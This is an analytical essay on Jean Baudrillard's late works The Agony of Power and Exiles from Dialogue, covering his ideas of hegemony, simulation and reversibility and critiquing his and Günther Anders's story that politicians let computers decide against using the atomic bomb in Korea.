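# Jean Baudrillard's The Agony of Power and Exiles from Dialogue on digital hegemony

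## The two books and the ideas they assume

*The Agony of Power* and *Exiles from Dialogue* are two late books by the French sociologist and philosopher Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007). The first collects lectures on what he called hegemony, a form of rule that works through networks and calculation and that people help to run. The second is a set of conversations with the Argentine philosopher Enrique Valiente Noailles. It ranges more widely, over God, cloning, language and what screens do to thought. Both rely on a vocabulary Baudrillard had built up over thirty years.

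Baudrillard came from Reims, where his grandparents were peasants and his parents civil servants. He trained as a Germanist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jean Baudrillard*, he taught in a lycée and translated Bertolt Brecht and Peter Weiss before he moved into sociology in the 1960s under Henri Lefebvre, a Marxist critic of everyday life. Lefebvre taught at Nanterre, a radical campus outside Paris that played a leading part in the student revolt of May 1968. In his first books, Baudrillard argued that people buy consumer goods as much for the prestige they signal as for their use. He broke with Marxism in 1973 because he thought it put production at the centre of life, just as capitalism did. The books that followed made him famous, mostly outside sociology, as a theorist of postmodernism, a label he rejected.

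### The Agony of Power

Gane (2017), in *Ludicity, intelligence and power*, writes that Baudrillard began a last book in 2004 and tried out parts of it at conferences. It was to be about the conflict between the universal (values such as human rights, meant for everyone) and the global (markets, networks, technology). He had first sketched this conflict in a 1996 newspaper essay. In 2006 he learnt that he had terminal cancer. He told his translator Chris Turner that the worst part was the drugs, which kept him from thinking clearly. He died in March 2007 without finishing the book.

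In December 2010, Semiotext(e), the American press that had introduced Baudrillard's work in English in the early 1980s, published three of his lectures as *The Agony of Power*: "From Domination to Hegemony", "The White Terror of World Order" and "Where Good Grows". The book ends with an interview called "The Roots of Evil". Semiotext(e) had meant to include two more pieces, but they went to another publisher, which released them that year under the title *Carnival and Cannibal*. The two books overlap considerably. In a review of *The Agony of Power*, Redhead (2012) found a passage on abolishing power that appears word for word in both.

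Sylvère Lotringer, the editor of Semiotext(e), wrote the introduction, "Domination and Servitude". He had already produced three books with Baudrillard, according to the European Graduate School's page *Sylvère Lotringer*. Lotringer calls the lectures an "intellectual testament" and finds two ideas throughout Baudrillard's career, that simulacra (copies without an original) have replaced reality and that reality's disappearance leaves room for a symbolic challenge. He traces the change in Baudrillard's politics to the mid-1970s, when Baudrillard was teaching in California and came to feel that society was "losing all its moorings". Lotringer also compares the late theory of power to the attitude of the militants of May 1968 and the Italian Autonomists of the 1970s, who resisted power and were just as uneasy about exercising it. Gane, by contrast, reads the last texts as evidence of a crisis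 in which Baudrillard came to doubt things he had believed since the 1970s.

The Paris publisher Sens & Tonka later released a French edition, Baudrillard's *L'agonie de la puissance* (2015). Its contents differ from the English book's, with three texts and, according to the library record, no interview. The first text, "Le jeu de l'antagonisme mondial ou l'agonie de la puissance", shares half its title with the main essay of *Carnival and Cannibal*. The French title also keeps a distinction that is lost in English. *Pouvoir* is the power of governments and office-holders, while *puissance* is closer to might. Baudrillard held that global *puissance* no longer quite needs political *pouvoir* to stay in control.

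That last remark comes from a lecture he gave in Baku, Azerbaijan, in April 2006, at a conference of the Académie de la Latinité. The printed text, *Les exilés du dialogue* (2006), has the same title as the book of conversations but is a separate work. The lecture is the third piece in the French edition of 2015, and its English version is called "Where Good Grows". The English title comes from a line near the end that inverts a verse by the poet Hölderlin. Hölderlin wrote that where there is danger, what saves us grows too, which Baudrillard changes to say that where Good grows, the genius of Evil grows as well.

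The lecture and the English essay seem to be close. Gane and Redhead quote the English edition with page numbers, and nearly all their quotations from "Where Good Grows" (page 81 onwards) appear in the Baku text in the same order.

| Passage | Baku text (2006) | English edition (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| People hand decisions to computers | p. 6 | p. 81 |
| Power is an embarrassment that nobody will assume | p. 7 | p. 82 |
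| One must now fight whatever wishes one well | p. 12 | p. 88 |
| List of everything human that is now obsolete | p. 12 | pp. 88–89 |
| An anthropological mutation, not a revolution | p. 14 | p. 91 |
| "Exiles from dialogue" as the adversary of hegemony | pp. 25–26 | p. 104 |

At least one passage in the English has no counterpart in the Baku text. Gane quotes it from page 89, and it concerns the old heretical dream of a single event that would bring a thousand years of happiness. While discussing the essay, he also mentions the footballer Zinedine Zidane's head butt, which happened in July 2006, three months after the Baku lecture. He gives no page, so this may come from another late text. "Where Good Grows" is best treated as a version of the Baku lecture rather than a straight translation of it.

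Redhead dates all the texts in the English volume to 2005, but the library record for the French edition lists lectures given from 2005 to 2006. The record is right, at least for the third piece. In the Baku text, Baudrillard refers to the protests against the CPE, a French job contract for young people, as happening at that moment, and those protests took place in spring 2006. He may have had an earlier draft.

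Sources disagree about the origin of the interview. Semiotext(e)'s description of *The Agony of Power* credits the interview to Lotringer, while Redhead takes it to be one with the French cultural magazine *Chronic'art*. Both date it to 2005. Redhead's attribution is more specific and so perhaps more likely to be right, but a reader who cites the interview should check the book itself.

### Exiles from Dialogue

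Baudrillard's conversations with Valiente Noailles came out before most of the lectures. Galilée, Baudrillard's regular Paris publisher, issued the first French edition, the 161-page *Les exilés du dialogue*, in 2005. Polity published the English translation, *Exiles from Dialogue*, in 2007, the year Baudrillard died.

Valiente Noailles, born in 1960, has a philosophy degree from the University of Buenos Aires and has taught at university. His other books include *La metamorfosis argentina*, on Argentine society and politics in the 1990s. According to the publisher, he and his friend Baudrillard met in Paris and talked at length "without any precise aim". *Exiles from Dialogue* has sixteen short chapters, with titles such as "The unbearable gift", "The cloning of God", "The vaccinated system" and "How to eat the nothing?"

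The title *Exiles from Dialogue* is a "mirrored homage" to Brecht. Baudrillard and Valiente Noailles swapped the two nouns in *Dialogues d'exilés*, the French title of Brecht's *Refugee Conversations*, in which two German exiles talk in a railway-station restaurant. The swapped title describes people who have lost dialogue, which Brecht's characters still have after losing their country.

### Simulation

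Baudrillard uses "simulation" to mean producing reality from models and signs that no longer refer to anything outside themselves. His *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) opens with a story by Jorge Luis Borges about an empire whose cartographers draw a map so detailed that it covers the whole territory. In the story, the map rots and the land remains. Baudrillard says that the map now comes first and people shape the land to fit it.

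Suppose a developer builds a shopping centre in the style of an old market town, based on a general idea of such towns rather than any particular one. Visitors like it, and after a few years a real market town repaves its square and puts up the same lamps to look more authentic. The real square has become a copy of the shopping centre. Nobody has lied, because the shopping centre, unlike a forged painting, had no original to misrepresent.

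According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baudrillard held that premodern societies organised themselves around symbolic exchange, modern ones around production, and present ones around simulation. He thought that models and codes now govern how people consume, do politics and see themselves, and that the economy is no longer the base that explains everything else. Many of his critics reject this last claim, which puts technology where Marx put capital and leaves little for political economy to explain.

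His best-known application was to the Gulf War of 1991, which he said "was not taking place". Fardy (2015), in *Jean Baudrillard, The Intelligence of Evil, or The Lucidity Pact*, reads this as a claim about the West, where the war existed only as guarded reports and grainy green footage from the noses of bombs. Fardy also compares signs with computer code, which is identical to the program it produces, whereas a word is distinct from the thing it names. The comparison conveys well what Baudrillard means by a sign that merely operates, but it is less convincing as a description of computers in practice, since a payroll program still needs accurate records of who works for the firm.

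### Integral reality

In *The Intelligence of Evil or the Lucidity Pact* (2004, translated by Turner in 2005), Baudrillard used the term integral reality for an "unlimited operational project" of making everything real, visible and meaningful. While simulation describes how signs relate to things, integral reality describes the extent of this project, which is meant to leave nothing out.

Parents expecting a child used to wait nine months to learn whether it was a boy or a girl, and they filled the time with guesses and names. Now they can learn the sex from a blood test within weeks and see the face on a scan. This knowledge is accurate and often useful, but it replaces something they used to imagine. Baudrillard claims that modern societies treat the whole world this way, and that their trouble comes from too much reality rather than too little.

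Baudrillard argues that once belief in God had faded, people faced reality alone, with the prospect of transforming it, and set about realising the world by technical means. But reality in the older sense depended on representation. Signs and ideas stood for the world, and people could compare them with it to see whether they were true. On his account, that comparison loses its point when technology produces reality directly, and what is left expands without any rule or final purpose.

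Baudrillard concludes from this that "Reality continues to exist; it is its principle that is dead," the point readers most often miss. In the French text, *La Réalité Intégrale* (2004), he adds that the disappearance is metaphysical, not physical. He means that "reality" no longer works as a standard that people share and can appeal to, though tables, wars and hospitals still exist.

Baudrillard knew that people complained that this kind of talk insults those who suffer and die, and he replied that his accusers were confusing the message with the messenger. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but his argument still has a weakness in its evidence. A doctor who checks a scan against the newborn is still comparing a sign with the world, and Baudrillard does not explain how many such cases would show that the principle still holds.

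### Symbolic exchange and the gift

Baudrillard contrasted simulation with an older kind of relation, symbolic exchange, which he took from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss and the writer Georges Bataille. Mauss had studied societies in which a gift obliges the receiver to give something back. In the potlatch, a ceremony of the peoples of the Pacific Northwest, chiefs competed by giving away or even destroying their wealth. Bataille concluded that spending and waste are more basic to human life than saving and usefulness. Baudrillard defined symbolic exchange as an uninterrupted cycle of giving and receiving. His own examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are ordinary ones, such as an exchange of looks or "the present which comes and goes".

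For Baudrillard, the unreturnable gift is one of the basic forms of power. When friends come to dinner, they usually bring wine and invite their hosts back some weeks later. Leaving money instead would give offence, because it would end an obligation that both sides want to continue. But if a host invites the same couple every month, always pays and always refuses to be their guest, the generosity soon becomes hard to bear. The couple can give nothing back, so they stay obliged to the host, and each new dinner lowers them a little further.

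A gift can also serve as a weapon against power. In a 1976 article, which Turner quotes in his introduction, Baudrillard argued that revolutionaries lose when they fight a system at the level of reality, meeting force with force, because such conflict only strengthens it. He said they should instead challenge it with "a gift to which it cannot reply", except by its own collapse. He was writing in response to an act of terrorism, and the most extreme gift he had in mind was a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this praise of sacrifice looks sinister in an age of suicide bombing.

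Some scholars also see the idea as nostalgic, a longing for primitive society that anthropology does not support. Baudrillard replied in an interview that he was nostalgic for a radical culture, not a primitive one. He more or less admits the longing, but his reply means the concept does not depend on a society of pure gift-giving ever having existed. His three-stage history, however, still seems to need one.

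### Reversibility

A gift that comes back to the giver is a reversal. Turner points out that the French *réversibilité* means both turning around and paying back. Baudrillard extended the idea to systems in general, arguing that any system pushed to its limit turns against itself because of its success. He wrote in 1976 that signs at the height of their coherence are "haunted by the abyss of reversal". Wilcox uses this line as the epigraph to *Baudrillard, September 11, and the Haunting Abyss of Reversal*.

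Antibiotics are a familiar example. The more widely doctors and farmers use an antibiotic, the more it favours the bacteria that survive it, until its own use, without any outside enemy, has produced infections it cannot cure. Biologists can explain this process step by step, by mutation and selection, but Baudrillard offers no mechanism that would cover drugs, empires and languages alike. Where he uses the idea without one, it is closer to a way of reading events than to a law.

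Baudrillard distinguished reversal from the dialectic of Hegel and Marx, in which conflict leads to a higher unity that reversal never reaches. In his 2004 book he describes two movements, an irreversible one towards integral reality and a "dual form" inside it that keeps undoing it, and he says we cannot tell which will prevail. He calls the dual form "evil", by which he means whatever resists unification, not wickedness.

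For most of his life, Baudrillard had assumed that reversal would come from the peoples and cultures the West had defeated. By 2004, as Gane shows, he was no longer sure. He wrote that if global power could itself answer a symbolic challenge, he would have to make "a drastic revision" of everything he had thought.

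## Hegemony as rule by networks, and what could oppose it

Hegemony was Baudrillard's name for the power that had forced him to think again. In *The Agony of Power* he contrasts it with domination, in which one party rules another and each knows who the other is. Russell's *Baudrillard's Endgame* quotes the central passage, from page 34, where Baudrillard writes that hegemony is "no longer a dual, personal or real form of domination" but a rule "of networks, of calculation and integral exchange". In his account, people who have won their freedom from the old masters now carry this rule inside them. "Integral exchange" seems to mean exchange that leaves nothing out, so that everything has a price or a score.

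A weaver in a nineteenth-century mill knew who set the hours and could join a strike against him. A translator who finds work through a website competes with strangers on price and ratings. She answers messages on Sundays because a slow reply would lower her rating, and she rates her clients in turn. Nobody has ordered her to do this, and it is hard to know whom she could protest to.

The word hegemony usually recalls the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. For Gramsci, a class has hegemony when it leads other classes by winning their consent through schools, churches and newspapers, with force in reserve. A rival class can win that consent away. Baudrillard's hegemony has no leading class and does not need consent in this sense. Pawlett (2014) explains that Baudrillard means complicity with the form of the system, not belief in anything it offers. The translator, for example, may think the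 ratings are idiotic but still keep her score up.

"Digital hegemony" appears to be a later label. Baudrillard never uses the phrase in the Baku lecture, though he writes of a "hegemonic stage" of technology and of hegemonic world power. The label fits part of what he describes, since he says that global power works through the "mental diaspora" of networks. But he also includes markets, mass tourism, public health and the war on terror, so a reader who thinks only of the internet will miss much of the argument.

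### The argument for a power without a master

Baudrillard does not set out his reasoning in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Domination needs two opposed parties, and the ruled can overthrow it because they stand apart from their rulers.
2. Under hegemony, the ruled have taken the global order into themselves and now help to run it.
3. So no separate party remains to overthrow it.
4. So it can come apart only from within, through its own excess.

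The new part of Baudrillard's account of hegemony is the claim that nobody is at the top. In *Carnival and Cannibal*, he describes a monopoly of the networks that "no one holds any longer". The idea that subjects internalise their own rule is much older. In about 1554, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations obey a tyrant who has only the power they give him. He answered that people enslave themselves, with the help of "little tyrants" below the main one. Pawlett shows how much Baudrillard took from this essay. If La Boétie was right, internalised rule already existed in the sixteenth century and cannot be what separates hegemony from domination.

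La Boétie also tells of Assyrian kings who never appeared in public. Their subjects hardly knew whether they had a master, and served more willingly for it. Pawlett sees something similar in modern workplaces, where staff deal with supervisors and team leaders and cannot tell who really benefits. The story also counts against Baudrillard, because the Assyrians did have a king, which suggests that not seeing a master is weak evidence that there isn't one.

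Baudrillard sometimes names a master himself. Gane quotes page 65 of *The Agony of Power*, "this is how America dominates the rest of the world". Others in his circle were blunter. In *Islam, Latinité, Transmodernité*, the papers of a 2005 conference to which Baudrillard also contributed, Mendes writes of "the hegemony of the Oval Office". Mendes agrees that submission has become virtual and invisible, but he hopes that a European Union enlarged by Turkey could stand up to Washington, which would make the Union an opponent of the ordinary kind.

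States can also control networks by direct order. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for about five days to stop mass protests. The protests grew, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February. Baudrillard could have claimed the outcome as a reversal, but a government gave the order and the telephone companies carried it out.

The case of firms is harder to decide. In the January 2025 issue of the journal Baudrillard Now, the political theorist François Debrix applies Baudrillard's idea of the "perfect crime", which eliminates the real world by verifying and completing everything in it, to artificial intelligence. Debrix works from earlier books than *The Agony of Power* but reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that humans wanted this outcome all along and made a kind of pact with their machines to get it. He therefore thinks it is probably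 pointless to ask Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft or IBM to adjust their AI products to suit people. Yet these firms have addresses and chief executives, and Debrix does not say that changing their products is impossible. He also discusses the fear that humans may soon lose control of AI, which implies that somebody controls it now.

Baudrillard could reply that the owners are as captive as the users. A chief executive who slowed down would lose customers to a rival, so holding the position does not bring the freedom to act differently. Pawlett makes a related point when he says that what people owe the system far exceeds the small rent they pay to Microsoft or Apple. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a secret committee running the world, but it does not show that owners and users are equally powerless. The owner of the translator's website sets the commission and can close her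 account, while she has no similar power over him.

The word "system" also makes power look more unified than it is. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help it unlock a dead gunman's phone, and Apple fought the order in court. Baudrillard's account places both in the same hegemony, but they wanted opposite things, and the outcome mattered to anyone with a phone. Putting every institution into one system hides conflicts like this and the opportunities they give people to resist.

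Gane similarly objects that old and new forms of power exist side by side. Gane argues that Baudrillard looks only at the leading edge of modernity and so assumes that everything behind it is finished. A seamstress whose orders arrive through a global supply network may also have a foreman who locks the fire door. She lives under both hegemony and domination, and she could still win a strike against the foreman. I think this is the most damaging objection to the theory as Baudrillard states it, though it leaves room for the smaller claim that rule through networks is a real and growing part of power.

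### Whether everyone takes part

Baudrillard calls people "victims and accomplices at one and the same time". Pawlett gives the example of employees who drive themselves to work harder, some to win promotion and others just to keep their jobs. He limits this description to people in the West in fairly privileged positions. He also points out that Baudrillard did not ignore differences in power. Baudrillard thought that those who are hardest on themselves tend to end up in authority, where they use their own sacrifices to demand greater ones from others.

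The limit matters because, as Baudrillard says in the Baku lecture, "the immense majority" will never have had access to the universal. Only the idea that everyone would one day share in it, he writes, could justify the violence done in its name. He points to the barbed wire at Melilla, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast, and to the barriers on the Mexican border and in Israel. A man stuck outside the fence at Melilla does not help to run the global order, so he looks very much like the second party that is supposed to have vanished.

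Baudrillard can answer with his distinction between the universal and the global, since a person can lack the rights that belong to the universal and still depend on global markets and networks. The man at Melilla probably has a phone, and he may have left home because the world price of his crop fell. The networks affect him, but that does not make him an accomplice. Baudrillard also says that even Westerners are already "virtually exiled," but this narrows the gap between the two sides of the fence only by using the word "exile" very loosely. Complicity describes the comfortable part of the world quite well, but it would have to describe everyone for hegemony to have no outside opponent.

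Baudrillard argues that hegemony must break up from within. Because nobody controls world power, he says, nobody controls the process that breaks it up either, and that process "cannot be stopped". But a lack of control does not mean that something will break up. Nobody controls the English language, and it is not breaking up. Nor does it make a process unstoppable, since people put out forest fires that nobody started. Pawlett, a sympathetic reader, asks why the resistance inside the system must always return and why, if the system is so fragile, it has not already collapsed. He wonders whether Baudrillard simply takes this on faith.

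### What becomes of criticism

Baudrillard thought that under domination, rulers absorbed their enemies. Strikers became trade unions, unions gained a place in negotiations, and both sides changed. In a passage of *Carnival and Cannibal* reproduced on the website Aphelis, he writes that hegemony, instead of absorbing opponents, treats them as "eccentric and residual" and excommunicates whatever does not fit. He compares this to the theological view that Evil does not exist, which leaves nothing to fight.

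Critics who stay inside the system fare no better, because they secretly make peace with whatever they denounce. Russell's example is the graffiti artist Banksy, whose stencils mock consumerism. The owners of a building in Melbourne protected one of them with a sheet of plastic. In 2008 vandals poured silver paint behind the sheet and wrote "Banksy woz ere", and the public was outraged at the loss of a work estimated to be worth $470,000. Banksy's graffiti was an attack on property, but people now defended it as property against other graffiti. Pawlett adds that the system now solicits criticism. Complaints about bankers' bonuses and corporate tax avoidance are routine, and they give the authorities a problem they can be seen to tackle.

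These examples show that institutions often absorb criticism, but not that they always do. When Baudrillard spoke in Baku, he dismissed the French protests against the CPE as insignificant when judged by their own aims. Yet on 10 April 2006, nine days before the conference opened, the French government had dropped the contract, as the students and unions who marched and went on strike had demanded. Baudrillard could reply, correctly, that this concession left the global order as it was. But if even a victory counts as absorption, it is hard to see what evidence could ever count against his claim.

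Baudrillard did not exempt himself, and Russell quotes his admission that "what I am saying here belongs to this discourse", along with his warning that there is "no hope" of resisting hegemony with the old means of revolt and critical thought. Critics such as the philosopher Douglas Kellner take statements like these as signs of a closed metaphysics. Russell thinks Baudrillard is deliberately performing a paradox to keep open a question that ordinary political theory closes. He cites the last line of "Where Good Grows", where Baudrillard says that nothing is decided and "the suspense remains total". Russell's reading clears Baudrillard of fatalism, but if the account of hegemony is a warning and not a description, it gives people much less reason to abandon strikes and elections.

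### Why Baudrillard stopped expecting the defeated to win

Baudrillard had tied his hope for the defeated to a fable by Borges about peoples trapped behind mirrors, but he gave up that hope in *Carnival and Cannibal*. Gane shows that Baudrillard came to see the subjugated as growing more like their masters, copying them "grotesquely" and exaggerating the marks of their own servitude. He still called this a form of revenge, since a bad copy makes the original look ridiculous, but said it was "lethal for both".

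Baudrillard had also come to think that the West could issue challenges. It mocks and strips away whatever it once held sacred, and so dares everyone else to do the same. Pawlett likens this to a potlatch, with shared values in place of blankets and copper. The West's ability to issue challenges took away the one advantage the weak had over their rulers, which explains the drastic revision.

Baudrillard offers little evidence for the revision. A country that adopts a parliament or a pop chart may be mimicking the West, but it may also have its own uses for them, and he does not ask the people concerned.

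### Rogue events and white terror

With organised revolution ruled out, Baudrillard looks for opposition in "rogue events", a term he coins in the Baku lecture by analogy with rogue states. He describes these events as unpredictable and without continuity or reference, and contrasts them with "fake events", by which he means most of present-day politics. Rogue events happen in what he calls a non-Euclidean space, where effects are out of all proportion to causes and a frontal attack bends back on the attacker.

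His chief example is the attack of 11 September 2001. The Empire State Building, he says, belonged to an age of rivalry, when skyscrapers were built to outdo one another. The twin towers of the World Trade Center could be compared only with each other, so they represented a power with nothing outside itself. An earlier bomb in the basement (he dates it to 1996, though it went off in 1993) had failed to bring them down. He briefly mentions technical reasons, but thinks it failed mainly because such a power has no foundations in ordinary space. On his account, the hijackers succeeded because they turned the system's own technology against it and added their own deaths, to which it had no response. He calls this a "stroke of genius" and compares it to a martial art. He also says that terrorism will not overthrow the world order.

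The September 11 attacks fit Baudrillard's definition of a rogue event badly. A rogue event is supposed to belong to no political programme, but Osama bin Laden had published one, which included driving American troops out of Saudi Arabia. Baudrillard also says that such terrorism has no truly objective causes or consequences, but the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and led to the invasion of Afghanistan. He might answer that their effect on the imagination went far beyond anything bin Laden planned. That seems right, but it makes them a political event with a large symbolic effect, which is more ordinary than a rogue event.

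He then stretches the category to include Hurricane Katrina, the 2004 tsunami, mad cow disease, a New York power cut and a heatwave, because all of them disturb the world order and seem to set one another off. He concedes that disasters strike the poorest hardest, but replies that they reveal discrimination that already existed. Some of these disasters did reveal it, but a category that includes both a massacre and a heatwave cannot explain much about either.

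Baudrillard is more convincing on what governments do after terrorist attacks. "White terror" originally meant the violence of royalists against revolutionaries in France. Baudrillard uses it for security measures that spread the fear they are meant to calm and wear away liberty, democracy and human rights. He says this was the trap the terrorists had set. For example, a bag search at a railway station reminds passengers of bombs, their worry creates demand for more searches, and no official wants to be the one who ended them. Russell mentions the Patriot Act, which suspended some civil liberties in the United States after the September 11 attacks.

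Baudrillard again goes too far when he says that all vigilance feeds the terror. He treats the bird flu alarm of 2005 and 2006 as a masquerade in which wild ducks play the terrorists, and calls the virus a thing of the mind. By the time he spoke, it had killed about a hundred people, more than half of those known to have caught it. The Patriot Act raises a different problem for him, because it shows that white terror is the work of identifiable people whom voters can remove. Congress passed the act, a president signed it, and Congress later let some of its powers lapse.

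Baudrillard found smaller rogue events in France: the first round of the 2002 presidential election, which put the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen into the run-off, the No vote in the 2005 referendum on a European constitution, and the riots that spread through French suburbs that autumn. He claims that the No voters and the rioters both demanded not to be integrated into any model, least of all an ideal one. The suggestion is interesting because politicians usually assume that excluded people want to be let in. But he quotes nobody who voted or rioted. The riots began after two teenagers died while hiding from the police, and anger at the police explains a good deal of the rioting without reference to hegemony.

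### The exiles of dialogue and the double refusal

Near the end of the lecture, Baudrillard says he thinks the only adversary equal to hegemony lies with the beings "most foreign to the will", the exiles from dialogue, representation, knowledge and history. He also calls them the "less dead than us", reversing a taunt by the essayist Philippe Muray, who had told the jihadists that the West would beat them because it was more dead than they were. This group includes migrants at the walls and, to a lesser extent, the voters and rioters. Gane adds an example from the late essays, the American murderer Gary Gilmore, who refused to let anyone cancel his execution.

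These people share no cause, and Baudrillard does not want them to have one. He attributes the revolt less to anyone's will or desire than to an evil genius in the world itself that refuses globalisation. This keeps the exiles from becoming another party with a programme, which hegemony could absorb. It also makes them strange adversaries, because a migrant who climbs a fence usually wants something definite, such as a job or safety, and Baudrillard can count him as an exile only by setting that aside.

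Gane complains that none of this proposes any constructive action. He finds no social movement in the late essays, no local or national politics, almost nothing on ecology and no way of coming to terms with digital technology. He says the refusals "are not going anywhere". Baudrillard's best answer is that constructive action would mean building another power. He holds that power itself must be abolished, which requires people to refuse to dominate as strongly as they refuse to be dominated. In the passage Redhead quotes, Baudrillard adds that if both refusals had equal energy, "we would long ago have stopped dreaming of revolution". Revolutionaries have mostly refused only to be dominated, and so have tended to dominate others in turn.

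The idea fits hegemony better than the old idea of revolt. If people carry the master inside them, refusing to dominate has to begin with how they treat themselves and those just below them. Pawlett connects this with Baudrillard's interest in giving up the will. Those who rule by steering people's choices have little to steer when people decline to choose.

A worker offered the job of team leader might refuse on these grounds, wanting neither to take orders nor to pass them on. The firm will then offer the job to the next person on the list, who may enjoy it. If everyone on the list refuses, the firm has a real problem. La Boétie had much the same thing in mind when he told subjects simply to stop serving. But the workers would have to agree to refuse beforehand, which means talking to one another and organising, and Baudrillard's theory allows for neither.

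## Handing human decisions to computers

Baudrillard's clearest example of a power that nobody holds, given near the start of "Where Good Grows", is a decision he thought a machine had made. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War, wanted to use the atomic bomb. The politicians took the decision away from him and gave it to a "battery of computers", which calculated the political and economic benefit of the operation. The results came out against the bomb, and the politicians decided not to use it.

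Baudrillard admits that this avoided a nuclear clash, which most people would count as a lucky escape, but he calls it a catastrophe worse than the bomb's destruction. He describes a "kidnapping" of human intelligence for the benefit of artificial intelligence. In the English edition, which Gane quotes, the event "marks the point where humans definitively renounced their destiny" in favour of technology. Earlier peoples had left decisions to God or to chance, but in his view these politicians gave in to a technical copy of their own thinking and agreed that it was better.

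### Anders and Promethean shame

Baudrillard took the story, and much of the thinking behind it, from the German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992). Anders wrote his dissertation under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and fled Germany in 1933. According to Against the Current (2026), he spent fourteen years in exile in the United States, settled in Vienna in 1950 and became a staunch opponent of nuclear weapons. His main book, *The Obsolescence of Man*, came out in German in 1956. By obsolescence he meant that people no longer measure up to the machines they have made.

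Anders called the feeling that goes with this "Promethean shame," after Prometheus, the Titan who made human beings and stole fire for them in Greek myth. Grigenti's *Günther Anders* defines it as shame at the "embarrassingly high quality" of the objects people have built. They are ashamed that they were born rather than designed.

In *L'obsolescence de l'homme*, the French edition of his book, Anders (1956) describes visiting a dying man in a Californian hospital. The man asked whether the doctors could preserve people, like fruit, and whether they kept any "spare men", like spare bulbs. His last words were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders concluded that the man was ashamed to be a single perishable copy, while a light bulb continues to exist through the next bulb of the same model. But in English the phrase usually means "isn't it a pity?", and a dying man has plenty of reason to say that without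 feeling such shame.

Anders's related idea of the Promethean gap, that people can now do far more than they can imagine or feel, has better support. Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* explains it through Claude Eatherly, a pilot who took part in the Hiroshima mission as if it were any other task and later corresponded with Anders for years. We understand what it means to kill one person, but our minds freeze at a hundred thousand deaths, so we retreat into cold calculation.

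Baudrillard adopts both ideas. He writes that people have become the weak link in the technical process and must either disappear or re-engineer themselves to fit it. They turn themselves into experiments out of shame at being unfinished.

### How the two men tell the story

In Anders's version, MacArthur proposed measures that could have started a third world war, and his superiors handed the question to an "electric brain". They fed it only data about the American and enemy economies that they could easily put into numbers. Nobody asked it whether the war was just. After a few seconds, it calculated that the war would be bad business.

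Anders says this answer was more humane than the general's plan and may have saved humanity. He still calls the choice to ask a machine the greatest defeat humanity had ever inflicted on itself. In his view, people had never before let a thing decide their history, and perhaps their existence. The reprieve does not change his judgment, because people had waited hopefully for the answer and would have had to accept the opposite one too.

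Baudrillard adds the claim that the surrender was worse than the bomb and attributes it to Anders, who does not say this in the chapter. The attribution is odd because Anders spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons.

They also disagree about who is responsible. Anders thinks humanity did this to itself, since people built the machine, chose its data and submitted their conscience to it. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* stresses that he always holds people responsible, even when he describes machines that "assume responsibility" while humans disclaim it. Baudrillard writes that the subject of power, knowledge and history disappears, and human responsibility with it. Anders's account is more useful because it leaves people who can be blamed and who could act differently. He suggests in a footnote that being ashamed of Promethean shame might be the first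 antidote to it.

Gane wonders whether Baudrillard was moving towards a new humanism rooted in Anders. The epigraph of the Baku lecture gives this some support. In it, Baudrillard responds to Marx's claim that philosophers must change the world and not just interpret it. Baudrillard says that the world now changes anyway, and that people urgently need to interpret the change so that it does not end in a world without them. He would have no reason to say this if he thought people had already lost everything.

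### What happened in Korea

Anders calls the story an open secret and gives no source for it. Historians give a different account. In late 1950, Chinese offensives drove back MacArthur's army. According to History News Network, MacArthur begged President Harry Truman to approve using as many as 50 atomic bombs against Chinese positions in Manchuria, and later boasted that he could have won the war in ten days. According to Carnegie Endowment (2018), Truman hinted at a press conference on 30 November that nuclear weapons were an option. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days to argue against using them.

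Jennings, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, writes that American leaders seriously considered using the atomic bomb and chose a costly conventional war instead. Forces News quotes an author who thinks this decision was a mistake that prolonged the war by more than two years, but he too holds Truman and the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general publicly challenged his policy. There is no good evidence that a computer had any part in these decisions.

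The legend may have grown out of newspaper stories. On 20 June 1950, five days before the war began, the National Bureau of Standards dedicated a computer called SEAC, which Schooley describes as the first fully operational stored-program electronic computer in the United States. According to Ghosts of DC's *Washington’s First AI Panic Happened in 1950*, the Air Force used it to plan budgets, and the New York Times reported in a headline that it could "Remember and Decide". People retelling the story could easily have turned a machine that planned military budgets into one that planned wars, though nothing connects SEAC with MacArthur.

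Anders adds a sequel, which he admits may be "philosophy-fiction". MacArthur went on to head a company that made typewriters, and Anders imagines he wanted revenge on machines. The company was Remington Rand, which also built UNIVAC, one of the first computers on the market.

It matters that the story is false because Baudrillard presents it as the moment when people gave up their destiny. A fable can illustrate such a surrender but isn't evidence that one took place. Straight after the story, Baudrillard says that nobody is left to take on power. The real history suggests the opposite, since Truman overruled a general who had huge public support and then took the blame for it.

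### When delegation becomes surrender

Baudrillard's argument could still apply to other decisions. He holds that calculation replaced judgement and that people accepted its results as final. He thinks this acceptance ended the human subject of power and knowledge, a loss he considers greater than physical destruction.

Even if Anders's story were true, people would still have exercised judgement. Someone would have had to decide that the machine would count profit and leave out justice, and that decision would have settled much of the question before the machine started. A firm that ranks its sales staff by revenue alone has likewise decided not to count honesty with customers.

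The stronger part of the argument is that nobody can appeal the machine's decision. Anders points out that even if the machine had approved the plan, MacArthur would have acted only with its permission. Generals always need permission, normally from a president, but permission that nobody could question would be new. People in those years did question computers. On election night in 1952, as Ghosts of DC recounts, UNIVAC correctly predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower from a fraction of the votes, but the operators did not believe it and toned down the numbers before they went on air. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

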